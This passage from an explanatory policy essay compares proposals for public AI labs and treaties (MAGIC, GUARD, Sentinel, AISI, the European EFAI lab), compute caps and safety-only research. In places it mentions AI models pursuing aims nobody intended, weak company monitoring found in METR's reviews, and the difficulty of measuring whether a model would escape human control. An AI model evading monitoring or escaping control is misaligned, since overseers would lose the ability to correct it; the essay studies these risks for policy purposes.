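A treaty would establish MAGIC. The United States and China might champion it with a first group of supporters, but MAGIC would need to promise early and credibly that every other country could join. According to the proposal, smaller states would have good reason to join because they were likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI and had little influence over the companies building it.

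Members would also share the benefits. MAGIC's first products would be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and perhaps medical breakthroughs. Sharing such discoveries with one more country costs almost nothing. If the members judged MAGIC's systems safe enough, it would move on to powerful general-purpose AI, which the authors expected to automate a large share of the economic tasks that people do, and members would need a way to divide the profits.

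MAGIC would therefore go beyond safety research and eventually build the technology that Sentinel, aside from its search for safer algorithms, was only supposed to test and understand. The proposal's case for MAGIC's safety rests on the ban on everyone else, because a laboratory with no competitors is free to go slowly and to stop. If other developers evaded the ban, MAGIC would be competing with them using a slower method, and it would hold many secrets worth stealing.

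Wider membership also makes security harder, since each additional country with staff inside MAGIC is another possible source of leaks. The proposal was for many countries to take part in the ban and few in the most advanced research. That is sensible, but it makes joining less attractive to smaller states, which would give up the right to build advanced AI and have to trust a few others to share it.

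Hausenloy and his co-authors did not address political feasibility or the laws needed to enforce the ban. They imagined that the United States and a few other countries might begin with national moratoriums, which a treaty could later join. Their main precedent was the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry replaced those chemicals with substitutes that did much the same job, whereas MAGIC's members would have to give up the more powerful technology before anyone had shown that a safer substitute would work.

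### More powers, and a timetable

In *Taking control*, MAGIC became a regulator as well as a laboratory. It would certify national regulators and set two limits. Above a "danger threshold", a company would have to present positive evidence that its model kept the risk of extinction acceptably low. Above a "moratorium threshold", which Miotti again initially put at 10^24 FLOP, only MAGIC could build models. These limits correspond roughly to the Frontier and Horizon thresholds, except that companies above the lower one would now have to provide evidence of safety as well as undergo audits.

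MAGIC would set the limit on other developers' work, and so decide how much of the field to reserve for itself. A low limit would protect its monopoly as well as the public, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which of these was the reason for it.

The paper also proposed an emergency system for MAGIC that would detect a dangerous development, alert officials, and halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Governments would test it in regular drills, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. This part of the plan depends least on the rest, because one country could build it without a treaty or a joint laboratory.

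Under the plan, one major country would impose a national cap on training compute and build its own "kill switch". Six months after the British summit, governments would meet to consider a treaty, and within a year most of the leading AI powers would have signed it. Britain set up its institute for testing models, but no country adopted the cap.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains a draft treaty for governments to sign. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it set the limit at 10^21 FLOP, a thousand times lower than in *Taking control*, and had governments meet at least once a year to review the limit. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, the limit needs to fall by almost two-thirds between annual meetings. Starting at 10^21 FLOP would leave more room for error, since algorithms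 would take between six and seven years to make up the thousandfold difference.

### From a joint laboratory to a ban for everyone

Miotti went on to run ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) sets out a three-phase plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, build international institutions stable enough to keep the restrictions in place, and then develop powerful AI under human control.

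The second phase kept the joint laboratory but renamed it GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. In a 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti explained that GUARD would do research too risky for private companies and share the benefits with member countries once it had proved them safe. A separate International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the IAEA, would do the monitoring, whereas in *Taking control* the laboratory would have policed its own monopoly.

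Miotti also had better answers by then to the problem of using compute as a proxy. OpenAI had released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more compute after training, which a limit on training runs doesn't cover. He proposed comparing AI systems with remote workers. A system that outperformed them would be treated as having crossed the compute limit, however little compute its developer had used. He also wanted to cap the total computing power of each data centre, so that inspectors could calculate how long a developer breaking the rules would need to train a forbidden model. A developer might split a run among many sites to avoid this, but he thought the slow connections between them would make that inefficient.

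Other proposals from the period also exempted a laboratory from the general limit, but set a ceiling for it as well. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge under which a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could build models above 10^23 FLOP, but no one, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) used levels of risk instead. It would confine very high-risk AI to an international joint lab and prohibit AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed. The MAGIC paper sets no such ceiling and includes only the laboratory's own promise to stop.

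The futurist David Wood (2024) set out the disagreement behind these designs in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*. In his account, the case for a single permitted developer is that no pause can last. Hardware and algorithms will improve until some reckless group can build superintelligence, so a carefully chosen team should build it first. Wood preferred a pause for everyone. He argued that a careful team could still lose control of what it built, and that even a very secure facility could be breached. He also thought a pause might last longer than its critics expected, because narrow AI tools could help inspectors detect cheating.

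The treaty proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly came closer to Wood's position or gave the work to existing bodies. Scholefield and her co-authors recommended a treaty that would let companies keep building above a compute threshold, subject to audits, and give an international network of AI safety institutes like Britain's the authority to pause their work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances altogether until development could proceed without catastrophic risk, but let people keep using current, safe applications.

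Miotti's public case had changed by the summer of 2026. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, called for a ban that countries would enforce with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation, and did not mention a joint laboratory. He saw no technical way in sight to control AI vastly smarter than people, which removes the reason for exempting anyone from the ban. He still thought governments could monitor a ban, because so few companies make advanced chips and satellites can see large data centres. But he warned that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence might become too small to monitor.

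## Should a public lab be confined to safety research?

Neither Sentinel nor MAGIC would have kept strictly to safety research. One argument for a stricter mandate is that safety may otherwise be underfunded. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests this may happen because safety is partly a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool for detecting deception in AI models would cost $50 million to develop and be worth $10 million to each of ten companies. Together they would gain $100 million, but none of them would pay for the tool alone, and none would earn anything from its benefit to the public. A government could pay for it, but a public lab that also built its own models would have to choose every year between such tools and a better model, and it might choose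 the model. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose, yet both now compete to release the most capable AI.

A lab with nothing to sell also has less reason to play down a bad result, and companies have less reason to fear it. That fear limited what METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, could publish. Anthropic let METR see a lot of internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR doesn't develop frontier models, but a public lab that did would be one of those other developers, and Anthropic would presumably show it less.

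Finally, a public lab that does only safety research gives other AI developers no reason to hurry. If a government released a leading model, companies and rival governments would probably try to overtake it.

### Dependence on the companies

A lab confined to safety would have to rely on companies for frontier models. Ho and his co-authors, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, considered this problem for an "AI Safety Project" much like the lab Marcus wanted. The project would have large computing resources, skilled engineers, and access to leading models by agreement with their developers. Ho's group doubted that developers would grant enough access, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its outputs, or work out how to build a rival.

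How much access a lab needs depends on its research. Ho and colleagues thought people could develop evaluations through an API, the interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model. Research on a model's inner workings requires its weights and design, but the model perhaps need not be the newest. A lab could therefore do a lot with API access and some older weights. But it could not use them to judge a company's precautions, because the company's monitoring systems and incident records are not part of the model.

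Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, found that unpublished company material can change a reviewer's mind. They were assessing, for METR, Anthropic's claim that in July 2026 there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had intended. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing.

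Two weeks later, with much more internal data, METR assessed the risk from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Dependence is therefore a weakness, but building its own models would not free a lab from it. Researchers would learn almost nothing about how well Anthropic monitors Claude from studying a government's model. For that, they would need either a legal right of access or a monopoly like MAGIC's. The problem is worst for Sentinel, AISI and Marcus's CERN for AI safety. AISI lost access in September 2026, which shows how quickly it can arise. To find out how much access matters, separate teams could assess the same model with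 public information, with an API and with full access, and compare their conclusions. METR's reviews are a start, but they cover only one company.

Ho and his co-authors also worried that the companies would lose safety expertise they need in-house, and suggested dual appointments. But someone who works for OpenAI while judging its models for the state has the conflict of interest that a public lab is supposed to avoid.

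### The cost of keeping up

Company spending on AI makes any public budget look hopelessly small. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. The extra £120 million that Britain announced for AISI in October is equal to roughly two hours of that spending.

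This comparison exaggerates the problem, because much of the money goes on data centres that serve customers. The cost of equipping one researcher is a better guide. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. If a public lab gave 100 researchers the same allowance for 250 working days, it would spend:

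100 × 250 × $2,400 = $60 million a year

At $1.33 to the pound, that is about £45 million, or two-thirds of AISI's annual funding in 2025, before salaries. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, so the same work would cost an outsider more. A public lab would also pay much of its safety budget to the companies it was meant to examine.

Still, a lab that only studies models can operate on far less money than one that builds them. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network, the median cost was $168. Designing the simulation certainly cost much more, but AISI can reuse it on the next model.

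Inventing safer training methods is more expensive because researchers have to test them. A method that keeps a small model honest may fail on a large one, and researchers can only find out by training a large one or persuading a company to do so. This would have been a problem for Sentinel's search for new algorithms. MAGIC would have had the same problem, but the ban would have removed the need to keep up with anyone. Researchers could settle the question by checking how often safety methods that work on small models also work on much larger ones. If they usually do, a lab could achieve a lot with AISI's budget.

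### When safety research adds to the danger

Better safety methods can make AI more useful, and companies may respond by building and releasing more of it. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI do what people want. The method also helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. Ho and his co-authors counted expanding the ways people could safely use AI as a benefit of the AI Safety Project.

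A simple calculation shows how this could increase the overall risk. If each release has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, and the releases are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in *n* releases is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Safety research can make each release safer and still put the world in more danger if it leads companies to make more releases. Suppose that companies would make five releases with a 2% risk each. The overall risk is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. Now suppose that a public lab finds a way to halve the risk of each release, and companies feel safe enough to make twelve. The overall risk rises to 1 − 0.99^12, or 11.4%.

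These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. With ten releases at 1%, the overall risk would barely change. When the risks are small, the total is roughly the number of releases times the risk of each, so halving the risk of each release lowers the total unless companies more than double the number of releases.

Companies could also use up the safety gain without releasing anything extra. A company that tolerates a 2% risk might apply the improved method to a model powerful enough to bring the risk back to 2%. Competition makes this more likely, since a company that kept the whole gain could fall behind one that didn't.

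This objection justifies being careful about some kinds of safety research, but not avoiding it altogether. Withholding safety methods only helps if companies respond to the danger by waiting, and they already release models that nobody can prove safe. The objection applies less to testing than to methods that improve models, because a test can reveal a danger and give a company or government a reason to delay. But a test can also backfire if a model passes it and its developer becomes overconfident.

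Sentinel's search for safer algorithms would have been more exposed to this problem than AISI's testing is. MAGIC would have been less exposed because it would have controlled how quickly the most powerful models came into use. For a lab without such control, evidence of the problem would be companies releasing models faster, or giving them riskier tasks, after a new safety method becomes available. The method's effect would be hard to measure because AI is also advancing quickly for other reasons.

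### Research or enforcement

Some people who want binding rules on AI think that governments already know enough to prohibit the most dangerous developments but lack the will and the means to enforce a prohibition, so a research lab would not supply what is missing. They want governments to agree on "red lines" first and then set up an inspectorate like the IAEA to verify compliance. Governments dealt with the ozone layer in a similar order. They reached a political agreement first and tightened the controls as experts learned more.

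The analysis by Ho and his co-authors gives this view some support. They listed what international bodies might do and judged whether each activity would serve particular goals. For the safe development and use of AI, they marked safety research "maybe" and setting standards "yes". For managing rivalry between states, they marked safety research "no", and marked both monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips "yes".

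By September 2026 many governments wanted something closer to an inspectorate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, had called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. The group included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. They wanted qualified outside experts to have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance, and call states together when AI crossed agreed thresholds.

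The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Without the United States and China, an inspectorate would have no right to enter the places where companies build most frontier models. Ho and his co-authors had anticipated other difficulties. International bodies usually set standards slowly, and AI changes quickly. States may refuse inspections for fear of exposing their secrets, or stay out because they expect others to cheat. Negotiators agreed on verification for chemical weapons only with difficulty, and failed to agree on it for biological weapons.

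An inspectorate would also need the research that its supporters consider less urgent. Nobody can measure whether a model would escape human control as reliably as nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and AISI's directors told the prime minister in November that current safety techniques had serious limitations. The governments that signed the September statement seem to have recognised this, since they wanted every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. A safety-only lab could provide both, and the mandatory access they proposed would make it much less dependent on companies.

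The lack of enforcement is a serious problem for AISI and for Marcus's proposal, neither of which includes any power over companies. Sentinel, by contrast, was meant to become the core of a regulator, and MAGIC came with a ban. What companies have done when outside testers found something dangerous could show whether the shortage of testing or of enforcement matters more. If they usually fixed the problem or delayed the release, more testing would help a great deal, but if they usually went ahead, better tests would add little until a government could act on the results.

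### Building trustworthy AI

The remaining objection is that finding faults in other people's models is too modest an aim. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wanted Europe to build its own models. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues proposed an institution with the core mission of solving the scientific problem of trustworthy AI. It would pursue several lines of research at once and have enough computing power to train frontier models. They argued that the European Union could not "gamble on foreign, profit-driven companies" to solve the problem, or rely on regulation alone.

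The proposed lab was also meant to strengthen Europe's economy and security. Those are reasonable aims for a government, but they could conflict with the lab's core mission whenever the safest design was not the most profitable. The proposed budget was €30–35 billion over three years. Per year, that is only about a twentieth of what Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026, so cost is a much bigger problem for a lab that builds AI systems than for one that does only safety research.

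Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI when he co-wrote the 2023 paper with Ho, proposed a larger project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wanted companies and countries to merge their work into one civilian effort that would gradually become the leading developer of advanced AI. He summarised the order of work as "5-4-5". The project would first reach level 5 security, the highest in a framework by the research organisation RAND, so that nobody could steal its models. It would then work out how to reach level 4 in safety, the highest level on that scale, and only after that build AI with level 5 capabilities, also the highest.

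Brundage thought that a project far ahead of everyone else could take its time over safety, and that small groups could not catch up even by ignoring safety. He also argued that the best security engineers and safety researchers each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most advanced models. These are strong arguments for merging the leading developers, but not for a new public lab that competes with them, because it would divide the experts further and have no lead that gave it extra time for safety. Brundage was not sure that his plan was right, and thought the idea needed much more detailed work before governments could act on it.

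Unlike a lab confined to safety research, a lab that builds AI systems can use any safer design its researchers invent. AISI can only publish its findings and hope that a company adopts them. That is a fair criticism of AISI and Marcus's lab, and to some extent of Sentinel. But if the safer design carries a safety tax, the lab that builds it will face the problem that MAGIC's ban was meant to solve, and may add another powerful system to the world without replacing a dangerous one.

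On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, as announced in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will combine public computing power with private investment to create a research lab. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the initiative has more than €1 billion in initial funding and is meant to work on frontier models, partly to make Europe less reliant on American and Chinese providers. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

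Being a non-profit will not confine the lab to safety research. Its advertised aims are European sovereignty and new kinds of AI. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, gives models of the physical world as an example of the latter. The lab may also do safety research, but its aims leave it free to advance AI's abilities for their own sake.

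Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the Commission had supported the call for tighter control of frontier AI ten weeks earlier. Wanting strict rules is compatible with wanting a European developer, but the mood in Paris was competitive. At the same summit, eight large companies made a separate pledge to speed up European AI, and President Macron said he was convinced that "we can win this race", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

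The new lab, which should start work in the second quarter of 2027, may be too small to win it. Le Fil IA reports that it will have 100 million hours of computing on AI chips each year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. Elon Musk's xAI was already using a cluster of 100,000 when Juijn and colleagues wrote their proposal. This gap gives the lab a good reason to look for new designs instead of copying the companies' methods on a smaller scale. If its researchers test how controllable their designs are as well as how capable, their results could help show whether a public lab can build safer AI that people would choose to use.
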